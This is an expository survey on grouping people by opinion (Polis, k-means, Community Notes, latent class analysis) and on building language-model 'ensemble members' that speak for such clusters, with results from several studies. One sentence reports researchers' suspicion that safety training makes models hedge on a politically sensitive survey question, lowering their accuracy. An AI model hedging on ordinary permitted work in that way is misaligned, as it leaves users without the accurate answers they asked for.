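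When someone submits a statement, Polis automatically records that they agree with it, without asking them. Gelauff used each author's earlier votes and other participants' votes to predict whether the author agreed with the statement. According to these predictions, authors would probably have rejected 18.5% of the 6,980 statements with enough data for a prediction. Some of the predictions must be wrong, but people may well submit a view they oppose to see how others react.

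The grouping depends just as much on who takes part. Suppose P4, P5 and P6 never hear about the traffic consultation. The remaining three people agree on the first three statements and differ only on night buses. Since Polis looks for at least two groups, it would divide these three supporters of the charge by their views on buses. The results would no longer show any opposition to the charge, although nobody's opinion would have changed.

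For the Uber consultation, organizers invited Uber drivers and taxi drivers, and advertised on Facebook to reach people of different genders and in different places. Inviting people through identity-based groups makes it more likely that each side takes part, but it doesn't make the participants a representative sample. The size of a cluster therefore measures support among those who voted, not among the public.

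### How many groups there are

Polis reports and news articles often begin with the number of groups. Gelauff compared the number Polis had reported with the number it would produce by clustering the final votes from scratch under the same limits.

| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 13.4% |
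| 4 | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 10.7% |

The two numbers matched in 70 of the 112 conversations that had both. The fresh calculation produced more groups in 33 conversations and fewer in 9.

Gelauff could not reproduce the groupings Polis reported from the data that organizers can download, mainly because Polis updates its results continuously. Each calculation starts from the previous one, including its map directions and group centres, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. The downloadable data contain only the last state. Gelauff also found several bugs in the code. Repeated runs from different random starting points gave identical groupings in 97.8% of cases, so the choice of starting point does not explain the failure.

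Gelauff doesn't treat the recomputed numbers as more correct, and recommends that organizers run their own analysis once voting ends. The Computational Democracy Project likewise says in *Opinion Groups* that there is no single right way to find groups, and that k-means can detect only a limited range of patterns. The nonprofit keeps using k-means because the results are predictable and easy to interpret.

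The number of groups sets the number of members in an ensemble, and too few groups can hide a viewpoint altogether. Kawamoto and Aoki (2020), in *Democratic classification of free-format survey responses with a network-based framework*, collected 117 free-text answers to a question about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump before the 2016 US election. Respondents marked which of a few randomly chosen answers resembled their own, instead of voting in Polis, and an algorithm used those judgements to group the answers. Clinton's supporters and the people who supported neither candidate were together when there were two groups, but separate when there were three. An ensemble built on the two-group version would have had no member for people who rejected both candidates.

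Polis may therefore find two groups so often because many disagreements really have two sides, or because its method tends to merge smaller positions into larger ones. The recomputed figures give some support to the second explanation, but two is still the most common number of groups in them.

### Other ways to find shared opinions

Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in the 1930s, also starts with statements. Participants arrange them on a fixed grid from "most disagree" to "most agree". Because they place each statement relative to the others, the grid captures their priorities, which Polis votes do not. Researchers then correlate the participants' arrangements and extract factors, each of which is a shared way of arranging the statements. A person can be close to one factor, several or none. But the researcher normally selects the statements in advance.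 Studies also usually involve a few dozen deliberately chosen people, so they can't show how common a viewpoint is.

Latent class analysis is a statistical model for survey answers. It assumes that every respondent belongs to one of several hidden classes, and that each class has its own probability of giving each answer to each question. If pᵣ(q, x) is the probability that someone in class r gives answer x to question q, then the probability of a person's whole set of answers is the product

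pᵣ(1, x₁) × pᵣ(2, x₂) × … × pᵣ(Q, x_Q)

The software looks for the classes that best explain everyone's answers. Polis treats "pass" as a point halfway between agree and disagree, but this software doesn't have to, because it works with probabilities of categories.

The model can also estimate how many classes there are. *Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models* (Newman, 2025) applied it to a September 2011 poll of 1,566 people in the United States and found eight classes, one with only five people. The probability that eight was the right number was 0.74. Polis could not have reported eight groups, because its limit is five. The comparison is loose, though, because the poll data also included sex and marital status, so the classes may partly reflect identity. The model also does not solve the problem of duplicates, because it assumes that answers are independent of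 each other within a class, and seven wordings of one statement violate that assumption.

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, doesn't form groups at all. Users rate notes that add context to posts, and the system places every user and every note on a continuous axis. It predicts the rating that user u will give to note n as

r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

where μ is the general level of ratings, iᵤ is how generous the user is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The last term is the product of the user's and the note's positions on the axis, and is positive when both are on the same side.

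To see how this works, take two equally generous users at +1 and −1, and set μ to 0.5. If the first rates a note 1 (helpful) and the second rates it 0 (not helpful), the model can explain the difference entirely by viewpoint, with fₙ = 0.5 and iₙ = 0. If both rate it 1, viewpoint explains nothing and iₙ rises to 0.5. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful once iₙ reaches 0.40, so only the second note would qualify. (The real system also pulls all these values towards zero when it has few ratings.)

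The axis has no built-in meaning. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that reversing every sign leaves the predictions unchanged, so neither end is inherently "left" or "right". People have to interpret the ends afterwards, just as they have to name the groups in Polis.

One axis is probably too few. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings. On ratings not used for fitting, a second axis reduced prediction error by 6.0%, and a third reduced it by only another 0.3%. They interpret the first axis as left–right politics. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, mainly because notes about Ukraine and COVID-19 lie furthest out on it.

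How users are spread along the two axes matters more for building clusters. Among users with at least 50 ratings, positions on the political axis had two separate peaks, so dividing those users into two camps reflects a real split in opinion. Positions on the second axis formed a gradient with no gap. K-means would still divide it into groups, and people just on either side of a boundary would be represented by different ensemble members despite having almost the same opinions. A designer can check for this by looking at how people are spread along each axis before clustering.

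### What a cluster label should specify

Catholics would be Catholics even if nobody had surveyed them, but "the pro-Uber group" is shorthand for the people whom a particular version of k-means put together after 1,238 participants had voted on some of 98 statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) observes that similarity between Polis users is "implicitly defined by the clustering algorithm used". Similarity also depends on the statements and the participants, as the traffic example showed, so a member's label should state both along with the algorithm.

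That doesn't make clusters arbitrary. The division over Uber accounted for more than three times as much variation as the next component, and it would probably survive a few duplicate statements or a different algorithm. Other divisions may not. A designer can check by repeating the analysis with duplicate statements merged, with random subsets of participants, and with a second clustering method. Groups that keep reappearing are a safer basis for ensemble members. A small group that appears only sometimes may still hold a reasonable view, so its statements are worth reading closely before the designer drops it.

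## How an opinion cluster is turned into a member that can speak

A cluster, however stable, is only a list of people who voted alike. The 38 residents who want the congestion charge have voted on that proposal, but they haven't explained why they want it, and nobody has asked them about cycle lanes. To build a member from them, a designer has to give a language model the information in their votes. The designer can write the votes as ordinary sentences in a prompt, convert the cluster's position in the opinion space into a learned prompt, or train a model to score answers as the cluster would.

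### Prompting with distinctive statements

Prompting with statements needs no training. The designer picks the statements that set the cluster apart, adds how people in the cluster voted on them, and asks a general language model to answer new questions from the cluster's standpoint. The output is free text, and anyone can read the prompt and object to it.

Polis already ranks statements in a way that suits this purpose. The ratio from the traffic example, which compares agreement inside and outside the group, measures how large a difference is but not how much evidence supports it. Small and colleagues therefore multiply the ratio by z, the result of a statistical test of whether two proportions differ:

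score = (P inside ÷ P outside) × z

Suppose one person in the cluster agrees with a statement, one outsider disagrees, and nobody else has voted on it. The estimated agreement rates are 2/3 and 1/3, so the ratio is 2. If 80 of 100 people in the cluster and 40 of 100 outsiders agree with a second statement, the ratio is again about 2. By the textbook formula, z is 1.4 for the first statement and 5.8 for the second, and multiplying the ratio by z gives scores of about 2.8 and 11.4. The Computational Democracy Project, in *Representative Comments*, calls this product a "mashup number", which is a fair description because it ranks statements but has no natural unit.

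Polis looks first for statements that the group distinctively agrees with, and uses rejected ones only if it finds none. That order helps with prompting, because rejections are easy to misread. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), Anthropic's Claude summarized a Polis conversation from Bowling Green, Kentucky, and reported that one group mostly disagreed with comments about the opioid crisis, which doesn't tell a reader which side the group was on. A version of Claude that could take in every statement along with each group's votes was clearer, reporting that one group leaned towards treating addiction as a health issue and the other towards harsher sentences for drug users.

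Choosing statements for their distinctiveness can leave out important views that the groups share. If supporters and opponents of the congestion charge all want more reliable buses, the ratio for that statement is close to 1 and neither member's prompt will include it. The two members will then sound more opposed than the people they represent. An easy remedy is to add the statements with the highest group-informed consensus scores to every prompt.

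A model may also summarize a group's statements as a familiar political type. Claude's longer summary described one group as progressive and the other as conservative. A member whose prompt includes the label "conservative" can draw on everything the model associates with conservatives, including opinions the group rejects. The 2023 paper warns that models predicting votes may make a similar error by systematically misrepresenting participants whose views don't fit the usual ideologies.

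A designer can test for this by leaving some of the cluster's votes out of the prompt and checking whether the member predicts them. It should probably do reasonably well on ordinary statements. When the researchers gave a language model a participant's voting history, its predictions were almost perfectly calibrated, so when the model put the chance of agreement at 90%, people agreed about 90% of the time. The researchers still reject using such predictions to replace participants with simulations. A viewpoint ensemble comes close to doing this whenever a member answers a question that the people it represents have never considered.

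### Learned prompts and data-driven personas

A handful of statements leaves out most of the information in a cluster's votes. In *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, Li, Peris and colleagues (2023) gave the model numbers instead of statements. A data-driven persona is a person or group defined by survey answers rather than traits. The researchers built theirs from OpinionQA, a dataset of answers from 18,339 people in the United States to 1,476 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls. The method has four steps.

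1. *Placing people.* Collaborative filtering, a technique common in film recommendation, gives each person i a list of 16 numbers, uᵢ, and each question j another list, qⱼ. Training adjusts both lists to minimize Σ (uᵢ · qⱼ − rᵢⱼ)², where rᵢⱼ is the person's answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers only answers that people gave, so the method doesn't fill gaps with averages as Polis does.
2. *Grouping them.* K-means sorts people into clusters by these numbers.
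3. *Learning the prompt.* A small neural network turns a person's 16 numbers into a signal that the language model processes like an extra word before the question. Training adjusts this network until the model picks the answers people gave. The language model itself doesn't change.
4. *Answering as a cluster.* The designer feeds in the cluster's centre in place of one person's numbers.

Li and colleagues then tested how many of a person's held-out answers each method predicted. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

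| What the model received | GPT-Neo-1.3B | GPT-Neo-2.7B | GPT-J-6B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt: 13 demographic traits | 33.4 | 34.3 | 31.9 | 38.4 |
| Written prompt: five of the person's answers | 33.8 | 30.4 | 39.3 | 38.0 |
| Learned prompt: average of the person's party (6 groups) | 55.2 | 55.7 | 55.6 | 52.9 |
| Learned prompt: opinion cluster (6 groups) | 55.6 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 54.2 |
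| Learned prompt: religion and party combined (96 groups) | 55.9 | 56.4 | 56.5 | 55.3 |
| Learned prompt: opinion cluster (50 groups) | 58.7 | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.4 |
| Learned prompt: the person's own position | 60.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 60.8 |

Personal positions reached about 61%, compared with about 35% for demographic prompts, but the personal positions were learned from thousands of survey answers, while the demographic prompts were written without any training. Party averages that went through the same training reached 53% to 56%, so most of the gain came from the training and not from grouping people by opinion. Six opinion clusters beat six party groups by 0.1 to 1.4 points, and lost to the 96 combinations of religion and party on all four models. Clusters did clearly better only when there were many of them. Fifty clusters beat the 96 combinations by about 3 to 4 points, but most readers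 won't want an answer that presents 50 viewpoints.

New people can join the map if they answer enough questions. For people who took no part in the training, GPT-J's accuracy was 41% after one answer, 49% after five, 55% after 20 and 59% after 100.

To describe the clusters in words, Li and colleagues looked for questions on which a cluster's answers differed most from everybody's. Their measure is total variation,

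TV = ½ Σₒ |P(o) − Q(o)|

where P(o) and Q(o) are the shares of the cluster and of the whole population that chose option o. It runs from 0 for identical answers to 1 for no overlap. Asked whether expanding benefits for the poor would reduce inequality, 98% of one largely Republican cluster said not much or not at all, compared with 22% of everyone, which gives a TV of 0.76 across the four options.

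Another cluster shows why such descriptions can be unreliable. It also leans Republican, yet 99% of the people in it would make admitting more legal immigrants a top priority, and 96% said that reducing illegal immigration would do a great deal against inequality. On all nine questions for which the paper lists this cluster's answers, the most common answer is the option at the top of the scale, whether the subject is guns, online privacy or racial slurs. The cluster could be a real faction whose views would be lost if one member represented all Republicans, but these people may only share a habit of ticking the first box, or the pattern may come from how the data were processed. A member built from this cluster might therefore defend a set of opinions that nobody holds.

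Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, only multiple-choice questions and two ways of learning prompts. For an ensemble, the larger problem is that they tested the method on new answers to questions that other respondents had already answered in the training data, so it had already learned where each question lay in the opinion space. The learned prompt is also unreadable, so the people in a cluster can't check it. *Aplaud* (2026), a later paper, attempts the harder task of predicting a person's answers to unseen survey questions from their earlier answers. According to the paper, most previous fine-tuning modelled only demographic groups.

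### Learning several reward models at once

Votes on statements aren't the only evidence of what a cluster wants. Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between two answers to the same question. From these choices they build a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Under the usual assumption, the probability that someone prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

w(y₁, y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) ÷ [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))]

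A single reward model averages over everyone's preferences and can predict a minority's choices badly. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) simulated two groups of users with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, one reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

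Their alternative is to learn several reward models and the groups at the same time, with a method called expectation-maximization. It alternates between two steps, much as k-means does. In the expectation step, each person h joins the group u whose reward model makes that person's choices most probable:

group(h) = argmaxᵤ Π wᵤ(y₁, y₂)

The product runs over all the pairs the person judged, with y₁ as the preferred answer. In the maximization step, each reward model trains on the choices of the people now in its group. The two steps repeat until the groups stop changing.

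Suppose a resident has compared three pairs of answers about traffic. Reward model A assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 to her three choices, and model B assigns them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.224 and 0.180, so she joins group A. Her third choice fits B much better, but the method counts her entirely towards A.

In the experiment, the method sorted every user correctly by the fourth round. The case was easy because GPT-4 played the users according to written preferences and the researchers knew there were two groups. With real people, the designer must choose the number of groups. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), which restates the procedure, lists that number and the starting values among its inputs, so using reward models doesn't avoid the difficulties of k-means.

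A reward model also can't speak, because it only scores text. To get a member, the designer can have a language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score, or train a language model to write answers that score highly. Chakraborty and colleagues used the second method, but trained one model for all groups by maximizing the reward of whichever group was worst off. This produces a compromise, which may suit a general assistant but blurs the positions an ensemble is supposed to keep separate. According to *MPO* (2025), this training is also unstable and takes a lot of computation. An ensemble designer would instead keep the reward models and build a separate member from each.

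Newer mixtures relax some of the assumptions. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) objects that MaxMin-RLHF treats the groups as having nothing in common, and adds a component that all groups share. *PrefMoE* (2026) held its performance steady as the number of people giving feedback rose from 10 to 100, though on simulated control tasks and not on opinions. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let the weight of each reward model depend on the question x:

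P(y₁ preferred | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) wₖ(y₁, y₂)

Here πₖ(x) is the weight of reward model k for that question, and the weights add up to 1. On two datasets, the best of the resulting reward models were 5.5% and 1.1% more accurate on average than those from a mixture with fixed weights.

This flexibility makes the reward models less suitable as representatives of people. MiCRo assigns comparisons, rather than people, to reward models, so one person's choices can be spread over several of them. Shen and colleagues test their reward models on qualities such as clarity, humour and factual accuracy, which are standards for judging an answer that one person can hold all at once. A designer who wants members to stand for people should therefore keep the step in which each person joins a group.

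### New topics and the cold-start problem

In recommendation systems, a *cold start* occurs when the system has to make predictions without any record to go on. A member built from an opinion cluster faces one whenever the topic changes. A model playing "a Catholic" can answer a question about embryo research by drawing on a large body of writing by and about Catholics, but nobody has written about "people who voted for statements 1 and 2 in the traffic consultation". On a new topic, that member has only what its votes imply, and the language model fills in the rest with its own default opinion or with an identity it guesses from the votes.

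A model given an identity label will answer fluently, but not necessarily accurately. In *Beyond Demographics*, Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024) had four language models play 564 survey respondents in the United States and compared the models' answers with the real ones. Adding a respondent's demographic profile slightly reduced the average error for two models and slightly increased it for the other two. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a statistical model trained on a 2024 election survey in Taiwan. It predicted 47.0% of answers correctly from demographics alone, compared with 46.6% for always guessing the most common answer.

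A respondent's earlier answers are more informative if they concern a related topic. Chuang and colleagues used a survey of 64 contested beliefs in nine sets, such as the supernatural and partisan politics. People's answers tend to correlate within a set but not between sets. The researchers told each model one of a respondent's beliefs, then asked about others. The table shows the average error on a scale from −3 (certainly false) to +3 (certainly true).

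| Model | Traits only | Traits and a belief from another set | Traits and a belief from the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.70 | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Mistral | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.91 | 2.16 | 1.60 |

A belief from the same set helped every model, but one from another set made almost no difference to ChatGPT and made the other three worse, so adding irrelevant votes to a member's prompt can do harm. The benefit also varied by subject. ChatGPT's error fell from 2.58 to 1.26 on the supernatural but only from 1.41 to 1.34 on partisan politics, perhaps because the demographic profile already included political leaning.

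Ku and colleagues tested transfer with more context. They gave language models a respondent's demographics and answers to 28 questions, along with the overall distribution of answers, and had them predict the respondent's answers to 14 other questions. The best model got 52.1% right. A conventional statistical model got 58.3% right, but it had been trained on other respondents' answers to those 14 questions, which a member facing a new topic wouldn't have.

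The three language models averaged 67% accuracy on which party would do most for welfare but only 23% on where the respondent stood between independence and unification with China. The second question has an 11-point scale, which makes exact matches harder. But the conventional model got 56% on it, so the respondents' other answers contained information that the language models failed to use. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models hedge on such a sensitive subject. Every target question also had at least one related question among the 28, so even these results give little evidence of how well the models would predict answers on an unrelated topic.

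Clusters from one topic can be used for another when both topics divide people along the same lines. Party loyalty ties many national issues together, so clusters from a broad political survey should work better for a new tax proposal than clusters from a consultation on a congestion charge would for free school meals. A designer can check by asking people from each cluster a few questions about the new topic. If 70% of those who want the congestion charge and 30% of those who reject it support free school meals, the old clusters are still useful. If both figures are 50%, the two clusters' members would either repeat each other or invent a disagreement, and the designer should cluster people again on the new topic.

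Wu and Bodhwani set a stricter standard for treating a computed group as a real constituency. The group should predict answers to new questions better than simple descriptors or a few earlier answers would. Going back to the same people isn't always possible, since, as *Aplaud* points out, survey respondents drop out, tire of questions and cost more to recruit again. To be honest in that case, the member should say that its people haven't voted on the topic, then give their most closely related votes.

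## How well each grouping predicts what a person thinks

A member can speak for its group on a new question only if belonging to the group helps predict people's answers. The congestion charge example shows how easy it is to measure this badly. Someone who knows nothing about a randomly chosen resident can do no better than guess one of the two most common positions, which is right 38% of the time. Someone who knows where the resident lives can guess that urban residents want the charge and rural residents reject it, which is right for 30 urban and 20 rural residents, or 50%. Someone who knows the resident's position cluster is right every time, but only because the designer used that same answer to form the cluster.

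### Why the test needs held-out questions

A fair comparison uses a held-out question, one that played no part in forming the clusters. Suppose the same residents also say whether the city should turn some parking spaces into cycle lanes. Of the 38 who want the charge, 30 say yes, as do 10 of the 38 who reject it and 12 of the 24 who want rebates. By residence, 36 of the 60 urban residents and 16 of the 40 rural ones say yes. Guessing each cluster's more common answer is right for 70 residents, guessing by residence is right for 60, and guessing "yes" for everyone is right for 52. Clusters still predict better than residence, but their lead has shrunk from 50 points to 10.

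The number of groups should also be similar, because a finer division usually fits people better whatever it is based on.

Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023), in *Endogenous Partitions*, illustrate what happens without held-out questions. They took answers to about 200 questions on values in each of 81 countries, reduced them to two principal components and used k-means to divide each country into two clusters. They then measured how far a grouping reduces disagreement:

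r = (D − D within groups) ÷ D

where D is the average squared distance between two randomly chosen people, and D within groups is the same average for people in the same group. This is also the share of all variation that lies between groups, so it is 0 if the groups have identical averages and 1 if everyone in a group agrees.

| Grouping | Average reduction in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Gender | 1.3% |
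| Ethnicity | 3.4% |
| Income | 4.4% |
| Political party | 9.0% |
| Religion | 13.4% |
| Two value clusters | 41.5% |

K-means looks for the division that maximizes r, whereas gender and religion were not chosen for that purpose. UCLA Anderson Review's *Cultural Polarization Isn’t New — But Its Alignment With Political Divisions Is* acknowledges that this makes the clusters' advantage unsurprising, but presents the size of that advantage as a real discovery.

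Dividing people into two clusters can remove most of the disagreement even when there are no separate groups. Cutting a bell-shaped distribution in half at its middle removes 2/π of its variance, or about 64%, and cutting a perfectly even spread in half removes 75%. When Desmet and colleagues used only the first principal component, two clusters removed 68.5% of the disagreement on average, as one would expect even if people were spread along a continuum. Thailand and Chile, at about 85%, are better candidates for a real split.

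The cluster figure also depends on how much of the data the researchers keep. With 75 components, which retain nearly all the information in the answers, two clusters reduce disagreement by only 6.8%. The identity figures in the table were calculated with two components, so they can't be compared with the 6.8%.

### Measuring usable information

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these problems in a test that compares value profiles with demographic traits on six datasets. A *value profile* is a short text describing the values that seem to explain a person's ratings, such as a strong belief in individual liberty.

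| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Items | Ratings | Demographic traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (one poll) | US opinion questions | 10,000 | 77 | 731,000 | 11 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech | 864 | 19,000 | 37,000 | 18 |
| DICES | Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 160 | 990 | 65,000 | 5 |
| ValuePrism | Moral judgements | 4,500 | 31,000 | 199,000 | none |
| Habermas-Likert | UK opinion questions | 259 | 1,100 | 3,100 | 9 |
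| Prism | Preferred chatbot answers | 1,400 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 20 |

Each "rater" in ValuePrism is a value, right or duty rather than a person, so the dataset can't be used to compare profiles with demographics. The last two datasets contain so few ratings that their results are noisy.

The test has four steps.

1. *Splitting the people.* Half of the raters are for training and half for testing, with five different random splits.
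2. *Splitting each person's ratings.* Some ratings serve to describe the person and the rest are held out.
3. *Describing the person.* The description is either empty, a list of demographic traits, the person's own earlier ratings, or a value profile that a language model writes from those ratings. The best profiles came from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.
4. *Predicting.* For each type of description, the researchers fine-tune a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, to predict the held-out ratings of the training half. They then test it on the other half.

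The score is not the share of correct guesses. It is the average loss, −log P(y), where P(y) is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. A confident correct prediction has a loss near zero and a confident wrong one has a large loss. The *usable information* in a description g is the amount by which it lowers the loss:

I(g) = H(no description) − H(g)

where H is the average loss on held-out ratings. "Usable" means usable by this particular model, since a better one might extract more from the same description.

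Predicting residents' positions on the congestion charge from the overall shares alone would give an average log loss of 1.56 bits. Using the shares for each place would lower the loss to 1.49 bits, a reduction of 0.07 bits, or less than 5%. By this measure, knowing where people live helps less than the rise in correct guesses from 38% to 50% suggests.

A person's own earlier ratings were generally the most informative description. Value profiles kept more than 70% of that information on each of the four large datasets. Demographics usually added a small, statistically insignificant amount of information, even when the model received every available trait.

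OpinionQA was the only dataset where the full set of demographic traits, including political affiliation, predicted answers better than individual value profiles did. This matters a lot for viewpoint ensembles because OpinionQA is the only large dataset of the six in which real people answer opinion questions. The others mostly involve judging whether a text is offensive or which answer is better. Combining demographics with value profiles generally gave the best predictions, so each contains information the other lacks.

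### Clustering by value profile

Sorensen and colleagues also grouped people by these profiles. They started with 100 randomly chosen profiles as candidates, and had the trained model predict how someone with each profile would answer each item. The loss from assigning person r to profile v is

L(r, v) = −Σ log P(y | x, v)

where the sum covers the ratings y that the person gave to items x. The algorithm then looks for the set C of two, four or eight profiles that minimizes

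Σᵣ min L(r, v), with v chosen from C

The algorithm assigns each person to the profile that best predicts their ratings, and picks the profiles that minimize the total loss. It replaces one profile at a time with the best available alternative until no replacement lowers the loss. New people join a cluster based on their earlier ratings, and the test uses their held-out ratings.

The procedure resembles k-means, but it uses a written description of each cluster instead of an average. It therefore works even if no two people have rated the same item, whereas Polis needs participants to vote on overlapping statements. The description can also go straight into a member's prompt.

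Two clusters kept 60% of the usable information in a person's earlier ratings on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA. These percentages are not shares of all the differences between people. With eight clusters, predictions were roughly as good as with individual profiles. On the hate speech and ValuePrism datasets, the clusters kept less, though still at least 20%. Either those disagreements don't reduce to a few types, or the algorithm failed to find the types.

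The clusters also predicted better than the most predictive single demographic trait. Two clusters beat country on DICES, four beat religiosity on the hate speech data, and four beat political ideology on OpinionQA, in each case with no more clusters than demographic groups. This is consistent with the exception above, where the model received all 11 traits together instead of one. Li and colleagues similarly found, in their work on data-driven personas, that combinations of religion and party predicted better than a small number of opinion clusters.

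The makeup of the clusters differs greatly between the two datasets. On OpinionQA, one cluster is mostly self-described liberals and another is almost entirely self-described conservatives, although the algorithm had no data on anyone's ideology. Building ensemble members from these clusters would produce members close to those based on ideological labels. On DICES, the clusters all have nearly the same demographic makeup. The two-cluster version separates people with a high tolerance for offensive language from people who react strongly to it, and no demographic label in the data would have identified these two groups.

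The DICES result is weaker support for opinion clusters than the 60% suggests. Strictness predicts a person's ratings well because it affects every rating in the same direction, and some of that strictness may be a habit of using one end of the scale. A member representing "people who are easily offended" would help decide which texts to remove but wouldn't contribute a position on the congestion charge. The held-out ratings also come from the same dataset as the ratings that define the clusters, so the results don't show that clusters would predict answers on a new subject.

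### When identity predicts well

How much an identity predicts varies widely between countries. In Desmet and colleagues' data, ethnicity accounts for 22.5% of the variation in values in Nigeria, compared with an average of 3.4%. Income accounts for 19.9% in Chile, and party for 14.7% in the United States. Religion accounts for 41.7% in South Korea, where even the two value clusters account for only 51.4%.

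In South Korea, religion predicts values because the main disagreement is about religion. The country's two value clusters differ sharply on the importance of religion, belief in heaven and attendance at services, but hardly at all on most other questions. An ensemble member representing South Korean Buddhists or Protestants could therefore be quite accurate on religious questions but have nothing distinctive to contribute on immigration.

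Nationality can be a strong predictor too. When the researchers pooled respondents from China, Zimbabwe and the United States and ran k-means with three clusters, one cluster contained 96.5% of the Chinese respondents, another 98.2% of the Zimbabweans, and the third 79.5% of the Americans. Most of the other Americans were in the same cluster as the Zimbabweans. In a 1997 survey of Germany, one of two clusters contained 76.7% of the respondents from the former East. The algorithm had no information about where anyone lived, so these matches are not circular.

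Within a country, most traits predict a person's values much less well. The two value clusters differ by an average of only 0.4 points on a ten-point income scale and half a year of education. Not belonging to any religion is the main exception, with an average gap of 21 percentage points between the clusters. *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2017), an earlier study of 76 countries, found that ethnicity is a statistically significant predictor of values, but that values vary more within ethnic groups than between them.

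How well a label predicts a person's views can also change. In the United States, party accounted for less than 5% of the variation in values before 2000 and about 15% in the 2010s. Over the same period, the division between the two value clusters barely changed. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2025), in *Latent Polarization*, conclude that party supporters have increasingly lined up with clusters that already existed. Desmet and Wacziarg (2021), in *The Cultural Divide*, report growing differences by religion and political orientation in another long-running US survey.

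People can line up in this way without changing their minds. Suppose half of 100 voters support a policy, and two parties have 50 voters each. If 30 supporters vote for party A and 20 for party B, support is 20 points higher among A's voters. If 15 supporters then switch to A and 15 opponents switch to B, the gap grows to 80 points. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) warn in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* that this process, known as sorting, can look like growing disagreement over policy.

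They disagree with Desmet and colleagues about whether it is the whole explanation. In election surveys from 1988 to 2024, they found that opinion clusters in the United States also moved further apart, mainly between 2008 and 2020. The findings may differ because election surveys ask about current political issues, while Desmet and colleagues used a survey of general values. Either way, a party label is a much better guide to someone's opinions now than in 1990, when it was a poor one, and a designer should check it against recent data.

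### Training on demographics

Demographics could be weak predictors only because language models haven't learned how traits relate to opinions, in which case training should help. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, which shares its title with the paper by Chuang and colleagues. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people in the United States had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each person's ratings, with or without that person's age, gender, race and education.

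When the model had been trained on other ratings by the same people, adding their traits improved its predictions on all five tasks. Giving it an arbitrary identification number for each person instead improved them much more, and adding the traits to the number gave no further improvement. For people whose ratings had not appeared in training, the traits made almost no difference.

The researchers traced the initial gain to people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. The model could use those traits to identify each person and reproduce how they tended to rate. There was no consistent gain for people with common combinations. Anyone who tests a demographic member on the same people whose answers trained it could therefore mistake memorized individual tendencies for patterns shared by the group.

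Still, the four traits did not include religion or politics, which are among the stronger predictors in the survey data. The result is therefore good evidence against building members from age, gender, race and education to judge the tone of a text, but much weaker evidence against building a member to represent Republicans on taxation. Other researchers have found cases in which traits help more than identification numbers.

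These studies suggest that identity predicts opinions best when the question is about what defines the identity, or when people adopted the identity partly because of their opinions. Party affiliation meets both conditions on political questions. Combining several traits can also help, as it did on OpinionQA. A single trait such as gender usually predicts little on questions unrelated to it.

### Real averages and weak predictions

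It may seem odd that a group can differ clearly from the rest of the population while membership is almost useless for predicting individuals. The congestion charge example contains such a case. Support for the charge is 30 points higher among urban residents than among rural ones. Score each resident 1 for wanting the charge and 0 for not wanting it. The variance then splits into two parts:

total 0.2356 = within groups 0.2140 + between groups 0.0216

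Only 9% of the variance lies between the groups, and knowing where a resident lives doesn't help to guess whether they want the charge. Guessing "no" for everyone is right for 62 residents. Guessing "yes" for urban residents and "no" for rural residents is also right for 62 (30 urban and 32 rural). A designer who judged residence by the number of correct guesses would therefore miss the real gap between the groups.

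Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found that in three datasets, demographic traits only weakly predicted whether people judged a text offensive. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in judgements of the same text, and in one of the datasets, DICES, the maximum was 1.7%. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

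They describe each judgement as the sum of a general reaction to the text, a shift associated with the person's demographics, and a personal remainder that demographics can't explain. When a model predicts the average of n people, its expected squared error is

(error in the systematic part)² + σ²/n

where σ² is the variance of the personal remainders, which they assume to be independent of each other. Suppose σ² is 0.20, and that demographics cut the squared systematic error from 0.04 to 0.02. For one person, the total falls from 0.24 to 0.22, an improvement of 8%. For the average of 50 people it falls from 0.044 to 0.024, or 45%. The demographic information is the same in both cases, but in the average the personal remainders mostly cancel out.

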